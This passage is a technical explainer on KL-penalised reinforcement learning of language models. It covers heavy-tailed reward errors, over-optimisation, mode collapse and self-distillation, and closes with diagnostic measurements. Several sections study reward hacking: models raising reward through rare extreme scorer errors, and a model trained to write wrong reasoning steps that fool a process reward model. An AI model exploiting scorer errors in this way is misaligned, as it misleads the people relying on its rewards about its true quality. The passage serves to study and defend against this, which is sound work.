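One can check for this by scoring several rewordings of the same answer. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, two equally good texts typically differ by about 1.4s, so the target distribution changes the odds between them by a factor of about exp(1.4s/β). This factor is about 4 when β equals s, and over a million when β is a tenth of s. Averaging several scorers reduces s, and raising β reduces the effect of the remaining noise.

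### Errors in the reward

A tilted distribution exponentiates the whole reward, including its systematic errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the reward as true quality plus an error, and shows that the result of tilting depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

In the harmless case, quality and error are independent and normally distributed. Tilting then raises the average of each by its variance divided by β. If the variances are equal, half of every gain in reward comes from higher quality, however small β is. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if quality and error are independent and *light-tailed*, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality grows without limit as β approaches 0. Light-tailed means that the chance of a value above t shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, such as e^(−t).

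If the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than every exponential as t grows, the error is *heavy-tailed*. The average of exp(r/β) is then infinite, so no tilted distribution exists at any β. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t², which gives an average score of 2. One text in a million then scores above 1,000. A model that writes such texts 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base model, has an average reward of about 22 and a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.08 nats. A model that instead writes texts scoring above 100,000 once in 10,000 outputs has the same average reward and a divergence of 0.0013 nats. If the high scores are errors, users see almost no change in quality. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t), the same two changes would each give a divergence of about 10 nats.

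Filtering by a score threshold has the same weakness. If quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is quality plus the heavy-tailed error from the last example, then texts that score above 10 have an average quality of about 0.21, and texts that score above 100 average about 0.02. This happens because an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme error. If the error were normally distributed with the same standard deviation as quality, the averages would be about 5 and 50.

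Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the larger model's scores were close to a bell curve. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its probability under Llama was about e^(−1340). A model that wrote this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would raise the average reward by about 0.02, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13 nats. These reward models are now old, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. Rewards such as money earned or clicks received may well have heavier tails.

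Light tails also offer less protection if quality and error are related, as Kwa and colleagues think they are in practice. As 1/β increases, average quality under the tilted distribution changes at a rate equal to the covariance of quality and reward among that distribution's outputs. Quality therefore stops improving when the two are no longer correlated there, even if they are strongly correlated among the base model's outputs. For example, a scorer that rewards detail may be accurate for short answers but overrate very long ones, and a strong tilt produces mostly long ones. A fall in quality as the tilt gets stronger is known as *over-optimisation*. Kwa and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues in which true performance began to fall once the KL divergence grew large enough.

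One can test for degeneration by having people rate a sample of the trained model's outputs without seeing the scores. Further optimisation doesn't help if the ratings are uncorrelated with the rewards, and it does harm if the correlation is negative. In either case, one can raise β or correct the scorer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives evidence that a scorer improves when it trains on errors meant to deceive it. One model learned to write wrong reasoning steps that the scorer accepted, while the scorer learned to detect them. Using the resulting scorer to guide other models raised their accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier scorer, and by 5.3 points on problems unlike the training data. The experiment measured accuracy on mathematics and did not test how far a model can be optimised against the scorer before its outputs get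 worse.

Capping each output's reward removes heavy tails, but capping the average reward does not, because a model can still reach the cap through a few extreme scores while otherwise staying close to the base model. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that adjusting β during training to keep the KL divergence fixed would help. They argue, without proof, that a model could then raise its reward by making rare errors more extreme. A verifier's reward of 1 or 0 is already capped, but a wrong answer that the verifier accepts gets the same boost as a right one.

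### Rules that few good texts satisfy

A correct rule can also give a bad target if most of the base model's outputs that satisfy it are badly written. Suppose one text in 1,000 is garbled, and 10% of garbled texts contain a required rare word by accident, compared with one in 100,000 fluent texts. The acceptance rate is then about 0.00011, and 91% of the filtered model's outputs are garbled.

Both rejection sampling and training towards the filtered model would reproduce the garbled text. The simplest remedy is usually a prompt that asks for the word, which makes fluent texts containing it more common. One can also add a second rule or a reward for fluency, or first fine-tune the base model on good examples. Each of these changes the target, so one should read new accepted samples before training.

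### Targets built from a model's own answers

Some training methods have a narrower target than reinforcement learning with the same checker. In *self-distillation*, the model trains to match the probabilities of a teacher, which is a copy of the model that is given a correct answer, often one of the model's own. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* derives the optimum of this method, a tilted distribution whose reward is the average increase in an output's log-probability when the teacher is given a correct answer. Answers that resemble common correct answers therefore score higher than equally correct but unusual ones.

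Suppose a model always solves a problem correctly, using algebra 60% of the time and geometry 40% of the time. Seeing an example of one method multiplies the teacher's odds of using that method by 9. Without a KL penalty, the optimal model uses algebra 70% of the time. If that model then supplies the examples for another round, the share rises to 85%, and after a third round to 96%. A reward of 1 for every correct answer would leave the share at 60%.

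The same effect appeared in an artificial task with 100 actions, where the 50 rewarded actions formed two separate groups. GRPO covered both groups with any KL penalty above zero, while self-distillation collapsed onto one group at every penalty tested. When a method like self-distillation loses variety, raising β may not be enough, and a different training signal may be necessary.

### Whether a KL penalty prevents collapse

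A KL penalty only keeps output probabilities above zero, and a user will never see an output with a probability of one in a billion. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., ICLR 2026) argues that common settings already specify a concentrated target. That argument therefore matters more in practice than the claim, in an appendix to *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, that the penalty rules out collapse.

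The penalty does limit collapse, and one can calculate by how much. Any model whose objective is at least as high as the base model's satisfies

KL(π‖a) ≤ (gain in average reward)/β.

With a reward of 1 or 0, the gain over the base model is at most 1, so at β = 0.01 any model that diverges from the base model by more than 100 nats scores worse than it. A model that always writes the same 200-token text, where each token has base probability 0.5, diverges by about 139 nats and is therefore ruled out. At β = 0.001, the limit is 1,000 nats, so this model is no longer ruled out.

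A KL penalty strong enough to prevent word-for-word repetition can still let a model always use the same method in different words, because it penalizes this much less. Suppose the base model uses a method 10% of the time. A model that always uses it, with the same relative probabilities for its different wordings, has a KL divergence of log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats from the base model. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.023, so switching to this method raises the objective if it is more than 2.3 percentage points more reliable than the base model's average.

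### When the model cannot represent the target

For a reward of 1 or 0, the target approaches the filtered model as β falls, so it doesn't itself narrow to one method. Dymetman argues that training can still end in collapse if the network cannot represent the filtered model. For two models π and π′ with validities μ and μ′, and with p as the tilted distribution at λ = 1/β,

KL(π‖p) − KL(π′‖p) = [KL(π‖a) − KL(π′‖a)] − λ(μ − μ′).

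As β falls, the bracket stays the same but the difference in validity counts for more. When β is small enough, the more valid of the two models is always closer to the target by this measure, however badly it represents the allowed outputs.

Dymetman compares four candidates for the five-reply example, with the rule as the reward:

| Candidate | Probabilities of A, B, C, D, E | Validity | KL to target, λ = 5 | λ = 15.65 | λ = 30 | λ = 60 |
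|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always A | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 1.62 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Varied | 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042 | 93% | 0.10 | 0.84 | 1.85 | 3.95 |
| Mostly C | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 0.64 | 0.84 | 1.13 | 1.73 |

The filtered model is best at every λ. If the network cannot represent it, the varied candidate is the best of the other three up to λ ≈ 15.65 (β ≈ 0.064). Above that, the candidate that nearly always gives C is better, even though its total variation distance from the filtered model is 0.54, compared with 0.07 for the varied candidate. Above λ ≈ 54, the candidate that always gives A is better still. The candidates themselves stay the same, so the ranking changes only because λ does.

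A similar limitation could easily occur in a reasoning model. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%. The filtered model uses them 53% and 47% of the time and is always correct. But a model that can't tell in advance which attempts will fail can only change how often it uses each method. It does best by using the more reliable method 52% of the time at β = 1, 73% at β = 0.1 and 99.995% at β = 0.01. At β = 0.01, it almost never uses the second method and is still wrong 10% of the time.

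This example also helps interpret a theorem in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, which proves that a fixed KL penalty can leave nearly all the probability on one strategy if the gap between the best and second-best strategies' rewards is large enough relative to β. If the best strategy has a base share of 10%, a gap of 6.8β is enough to raise its share to 99%. The theorem treats each strategy as a single option with one reward, so it describes a model that can change only its choice of strategy. It applies less well to a model that can also learn to avoid failed attempts within each strategy.

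### An experiment with 27 sequences

Dymetman tested the argument on a case small enough to calculate without sampling. Each output has three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. The rule requires the first and last tokens to match, which allows nine sequences. The base model conditions the third token on both earlier tokens and satisfies the rule about 35% of the time. The trained model conditions the third token on only the second, so it can't represent the filtered model.

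Starting close to the base model, he adjusted the trained model by exact gradient ascent on average reward minus the KL penalty:

| λ | β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
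| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

Entropy fell from about 3.1 with a very weak tilt to 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model. Validity rose to nearly 100%. The total variation distance from the filtered model ended at 0.67, although a model with the same limitation could reach about 0.37. The pattern was the same for eight random base models.

The limited memory accounts for only part of this collapse. If a model of this kind always produces valid sequences, its second token must determine the third, which must equal the first. Each second token can therefore follow only one first token, so at most three valid sequences can appear. But a model that spreads its probability over 000 and two others, in the base model's proportions, satisfies the rule just as well as one that always produces 000. It is also closer to the base model, so its objective is higher at every β above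 zero. The loss of the last two sequences must therefore come from the search for the optimum.

Dymetman's control experiment supports this. He gave the trained model full memory, so it could represent the filtered model exactly, but training still collapsed at small β. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests lowering β in stages.

A calculation with the five replies shows how a search can get stuck. With the rule as reward, Sinha and colleagues' formula implies that the log odds of B against A grow at a rate of 0.06 at the base model. Suppose the model has narrowed to probabilities of 0.02 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.03 for C. Everything the model writes now gets the same reward, so only the penalty moves the odds back. With the penalty included in the reward and β = 0.01, the formula implies that the log odds move back at a rate of 0.0021,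 nearly thirty times slower than the initial drift. Training that stops after a fixed number of steps may end long before the odds recover.

The toy case proves that collapse can happen even with an accurate rule, exact gradients and a varied target. It can't show how often this happens in large models, which can attend to the whole text and represent far more distributions. Dymetman calls the general conclusion a qualitative prediction, "not a formal guarantee". The experiment also doesn't show that forward KL would be better in practice. The limited model with the lowest forward KL kept much more variety but satisfied the rule only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model.

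### Lost variety in reasoning models

Lochab and colleagues report that training on verifiable rewards raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k. Dymetman cites Yue and colleagues (2025), among others, for the same finding, and adds that pass@k sometimes falls below the base model's level. He takes this as a sign that training mostly concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already find. The Lean results in the section on training fit this pattern.

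In 2026, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* reported a more severe failure. In long training runs on Qwen and Phi models, accuracy rose and then fell abruptly. This happened with GRPO, two related algorithms, and GRPO plus a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty. Prompting the collapsed models for different approaches had also become less effective, so they had not just stopped using alternatives they could still produce.

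The paper defines a *strategy* as a group of solutions that the same training updates make more or less likely. On a set of mathematics problems, these groups largely matched methods that people would recognise as different. The paper then proves that training concentrates on one strategy, and that good accuracy on problems with varied answers requires several. The first proof assumes a particular relation between the learning rate and the length of the answers, and holds only with high probability. The measurements show that accuracy falls late in training, but they are weaker evidence that losing strategies causes the fall, since other instabilities could also make accuracy drop suddenly. Accuracy did not collapse on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, which the paper attributes to the small number of possible answers.

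Results from its remedy, Mesh Learning, support the proposed cause. For each training problem, another model suggests four solution methods, and the trained model attempts all of them. A penalty then slows the learning of any method whose correct solutions gain probability much faster than those of the others. After this training, Qwen3-4B solved 56.7% of the problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 43.3% after GRPO. Suggesting the methods without applying the penalty also gave 43.3%. With 128 attempts per problem, Mesh Learning's advantage over the best alternative was 32.6 percentage points. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain with single attempts is about four problems.

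Other findings are more favourable to ordinary reinforcement learning. GRPO covered both groups of actions in the self-distillation experiment, and a KL penalty restored most of the coverage that GRPO had lost in the Lean experiments. Dymetman also cites Li and colleagues (2025), who improved success on single attempts and over many attempts by replacing reverse KL with forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence. But the 2026 experiments, where training with a Jensen–Shannon penalty collapsed, show that such gains don't always last through a long run. Loss of variety is common but not inevitable across these studies, which differ in task, penalty strength and training length.

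Multiple-choice questions can be a misleading test of output diversity. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* found that GRPO gained much more than self-distillation from repeated attempts at science questions. But with four options, random guessing finds the right answer within 16 attempts 99% of the time, so a steep rise over many attempts may reflect guessing as well as useful variety. Proofs and programs are better tests because a guess is unlikely to pass.

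### What to measure

Comparing the same measurements on the base model, the target samples and the trained model usually shows where the fault lies. The measurements require access to the probabilities that the base model and the trained model assign to a text.

Comparing the acceptance rate with validity shows how much more often the trained model satisfies the rule. A very low acceptance rate is a reason to read the accepted texts before doing anything else.

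**KL divergence from the base model.** The average of log(π(y)/a(y)) over the trained model's outputs estimates KL(π‖a). For a rule, subtracting κ(μ), the lowest possible divergence at the model's validity μ, leaves exactly the divergence from the tilted distribution with the same validity. This remainder measures how far the proportions have shifted beyond what that validity requires. One has to subtract κ(μ) separately for each prompt.

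**The KL divergence from the target to the model** rises sharply when the trained model has almost stopped producing some of the target's outputs. When the target is a filtered base model, this divergence is the average of log a(y) − log Z − log π(y) over accepted base-model samples. In the 27-sequence experiment, it rose steadily as λ grew, while total variation distance at first fell because the model was producing fewer forbidden sequences.

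**Entropy.** The average of −log π(y) over the model's outputs estimates the model's entropy. This should be compared with the target's entropy, not the base model's. The average entropy of single tokens is a poor substitute, because a model can vary its wording and still use the same method every time.

To measure repetition, one can sample pairs of outputs and compute the fraction that are identical or use the same method. The inverse of this fraction is an effective number of outputs, which equals 5 for five equally likely replies. Long texts rarely match exactly, so one has to group them by method or final answer first.

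**Success over many attempts.** Comparing the trained model's pass@1 and pass@k with the base model's shows whether training has made single attempts more reliable but left the model less able to solve problems that the base model sometimes solved.

Applied to Dymetman's four candidates, most of these measures disagree with validity:

| Candidate | Validity | KL from base model | Lowest possible KL | KL from target to model | Entropy | Effective number of replies |
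|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.05 | 2.75 |
| Always A | 100% | 2.30 | 0.69 | infinite | 0 | 1 |
| Varied | 93% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 1.28 | 3.16 |
| Mostly C | 98% | 1.22 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 1.28 |

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* also proposes an early warning for reinforcement learning runs, the Mirrored Entanglement Index. Each output in a batch would update the model's token scores, and the index measures how similar those updates are. It divides the squared length of the summed updates by the sum of their squared lengths, so it is about 1 when the updates are unrelated and equals the number of outputs when they are identical. In the paper's experiments, the index rose above 1.013 before accuracy fell. That threshold comes from two Qwen models, so another project should measure its own starting value.

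### From readings to remedies

| Reading | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted base-model texts are already poor | Rule leaves mostly bad text | Change the prompt, improve the base model or add a fluency rule |
| Target samples are repetitive, and slight score differences separate them | β too small for the scorer's noise | Raise β or average several scorers |
| Target samples are repetitive although their rewards are equal | Base model is narrow | Change the base model or ask for explicit proportions |
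| Average reward rises, but a few extreme scores account for it | Heavy-tailed error | Cap each output's reward and inspect the highest scores |
| People's ratings fall as reward rises | Over-optimisation | Return to an earlier version, raise β or retrain the scorer |
| Target samples are varied, but the model's KL from the base is far above the minimum | Training has collapsed | Lower β in stages, or train on forward KL or a low α |
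| The model drifts as if it had no KL penalty | Penalty has no effect in the code | Check the estimator and whether it is in the reward or the loss |
| Proportions are right, but validity is too low | Training is incomplete or the model is too limited | Train longer or reject invalid outputs |
| pass@1 rises and pass@k falls below the base model | Lost methods | Balance methods during training or keep an earlier version |

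The most likely cause in the code is the K1 estimate in the loss, which Shah and colleagues found to have no effect on average. The model can then drift through sampling noise, as Huang and colleagues describe. If a system uses token blocking, repeating the measurements without it excludes that source of distortion.

When validity is the only problem, rejection sampling from the trained model is often the fix that takes the least compute. The varied candidate breaks the rule in 7% of its replies. Discarding those replies and redrawing takes an average of 1.08 draws per valid reply and gives exactly the filtered model's probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Rejection sampling from the candidate that mostly gives C leaves C at 90%, so the varied candidate is the better starting point even though it breaks the rule more often.
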